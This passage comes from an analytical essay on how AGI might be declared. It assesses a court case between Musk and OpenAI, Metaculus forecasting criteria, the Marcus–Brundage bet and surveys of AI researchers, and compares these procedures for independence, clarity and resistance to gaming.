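Musk's lawyers made a better point about the board that was deciding. They alleged that Altman had hand-picked OpenAI's new directors after his brief dismissal in November 2023, that Microsoft had approved them, and that they lacked the expertise to recognise AGI. Such a board might never declare AGI, because doing so would hurt Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare it too soon. People could suspect the same board of bias in either direction, which is a good reason not to let a company's directors decide. Musk was not neutral either, since his company xAI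 competed with OpenAI and joined him as a plaintiff.

Musk's federal complaint asked the court to void Microsoft's licence or, if the licence was valid, to declare that GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's next models were AGI and lay outside it (legalpdf, 2024, *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*). According to the complaint, the defendants denied this.

No court decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers split the case into phases, and in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) she ruled on claims about contracts, fraud and charitable trusts. She found no express contract between Musk and OpenAI but let a claim based on the parties' conduct go ahead. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his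 claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

A court has advantages as a judge of AGI because it can order companies to hand over documents, and both sides can question witnesses under oath. But it decides only what a legal dispute requires. If the judge had applied the definition in the 2019 contract, she could easily have found that GPT-4 did not outperform people at most paid work, and that ruling would have been little help in deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI by any other definition.

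### Forecasting questions with fixed criteria

Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, writes down its criteria before anyone knows the answer. Two of its questions ask when developers will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" a general AI system. One concerns a "weakly general" system, and the other sets a higher standard. Each question has four conditions, and a single unified system must meet all of them.

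| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound |
| Knowledge and language | Get 90% on a test of sentences in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Average 90%, with at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects |
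| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

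These criteria are much clearer than "most cognitive tasks", but they can still wrongly pass or wrongly fail a system. A model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it would fail the condition as written even if it proved new theorems and got every SAT question right. Gema and colleagues reported in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they checked in the 57-subject exam contained errors. Where the answer key is wrong, a system loses marks for correct answers, so even one that knows virology might never reach 75% in that subject.

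Conversely, a system could meet all four of Metaculus's conditions for general AI and still forget each day's work overnight, because none of them tests lasting memory or learning on the job. Metaculus would then record that general AI had arrived, even though Hendrycks and colleagues would give the system no points for memory storage.

Assembling the model car is probably the hardest condition for current systems, since it is more delicate than most housework and GPT-6.2 Astra was unreliable even with a simulated robot. The two-hour conversation is also far longer than the five minutes in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Under a definition that leaves out physical skill, AGI could therefore arrive years before Metaculus records it.

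Because the questions require a system to be "publicly announced", they would stay open if a laboratory built AGI and kept it secret. Forecasts on these questions therefore predict when the world will learn of such a system, and cannot show that none exists.

Metaculus's question on human-machine parity, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, requires a machine to outscore at least two of three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, on a two-hour exam set by expert interviewers. After the proofs of 2026, the leading models would be strong favourites. But somebody has to organise the exam, and a win would show depth in three related subjects rather than generality.

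### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to cover a wider range of abilities in the bet they made at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives that go beyond the literal text.
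3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to someone who is not an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
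8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The evidence is strongest for games and proofs. Astra's results on ARC Prize's games bear directly on the fourth task, and OpenAI has used the model to formalise a difficult proof, though the task requires formalising *arbitrary* proofs from the literature. Reliable bug-free code is more doubtful, given how often OpenAI's own agents fail at complex coding. The tasks of writing biographies and legal briefs are hard to settle from a few good examples, because the system must invent nothing and a judge would have to check many.

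Three of the bet's ten tasks call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel winner, which hardly any human has produced. A system that completed the other seven would still have to complete one of these three to reach the required eight.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as the scientific discovery, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and the judges could reasonably disagree. If they accepted it and rejected the books and screenplays, AI would need to succeed at all seven other tasks. A weakness in following films, for example, would then lose the bet.

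So Marcus could win even if AI does nearly everything an ordinary person can do. Brundage could win without AGI, since none of the ten tasks requires a system to hold a job for months. By the AGI Society's reasoning, the successes would be evidence of generality only if one system achieved them all.

### Asking the experts

A survey does not depend on the judgment of two or three people. In its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published answers from 475 respondents, mostly academic researchers. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The survey's age is a larger problem, because the respondents had not seen GPT-5, let alone Astra.

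The question was also about a method for reaching AGI, not whether AGI had arrived. Someone could think that larger language models would never be enough and still accept that a model with tools, memory and new kinds of training was AGI. The survey is a useful record of how sceptical researchers were in early 2025, but it cannot show whether they would call a system from December 2026 AGI.

Wording can greatly change such answers. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Asked when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Asked when machines could fully take over every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The forecasts were 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks and the two events ought to be close together.

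A useful poll on whether AGI has arrived would have to name the system and its scaffold and ask each respondent whether it meets each of several definitions. It should also report the answers of people who work for AI companies separately. If most experts agreed about which definitions a system met and disagreed only about which one deserved the name "AGI", the dispute would be mainly about words, but a single yes-or-no question would not show this.

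### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Independence | Clarity | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by an executive | Poor: the speaker's company may profit | Poor: often no definition | Poor: the speaker chooses the moment and the evidence |
| Expert panel of October 2025 | Good in principle, but OpenAI had to act first | Unknown: no published test | Fair: the panel could reject a false claim but not end a silence |
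| Court | Good | Depends on the contract | Fair: evidence under oath, but a case can end on a deadline |
| Metaculus questions | Good | High, apart from some outdated details | Fair: developers can train for public tests |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Fair: each side of the bet wants to win | Mixed: checkable code, but "Oscar-caliber" writing is a matter of taste | Good where the films, novels and games are new |
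| Expert survey | Fair: many experts work for AI companies | Depends on the question | Fair: hard to sway hundreds of people, easy to choose the wording |

Fixed criteria for AGI stop anyone from changing the standard later, but they also prevent corrections when an answer key turns out to be wrong. A panel can make those corrections, but it can also give in to pressure. One solution is to fix the definition and the kinds of task in advance, and let a panel with no financial stake choose new examples and discard faulty ones. The panel should also be able to start a review before any company claims to have reached AGI.

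Such a panel would also need the kind of access to unreleased models that METR's staff have at Anthropic. Forecasters and survey respondents work from what companies choose to publish.
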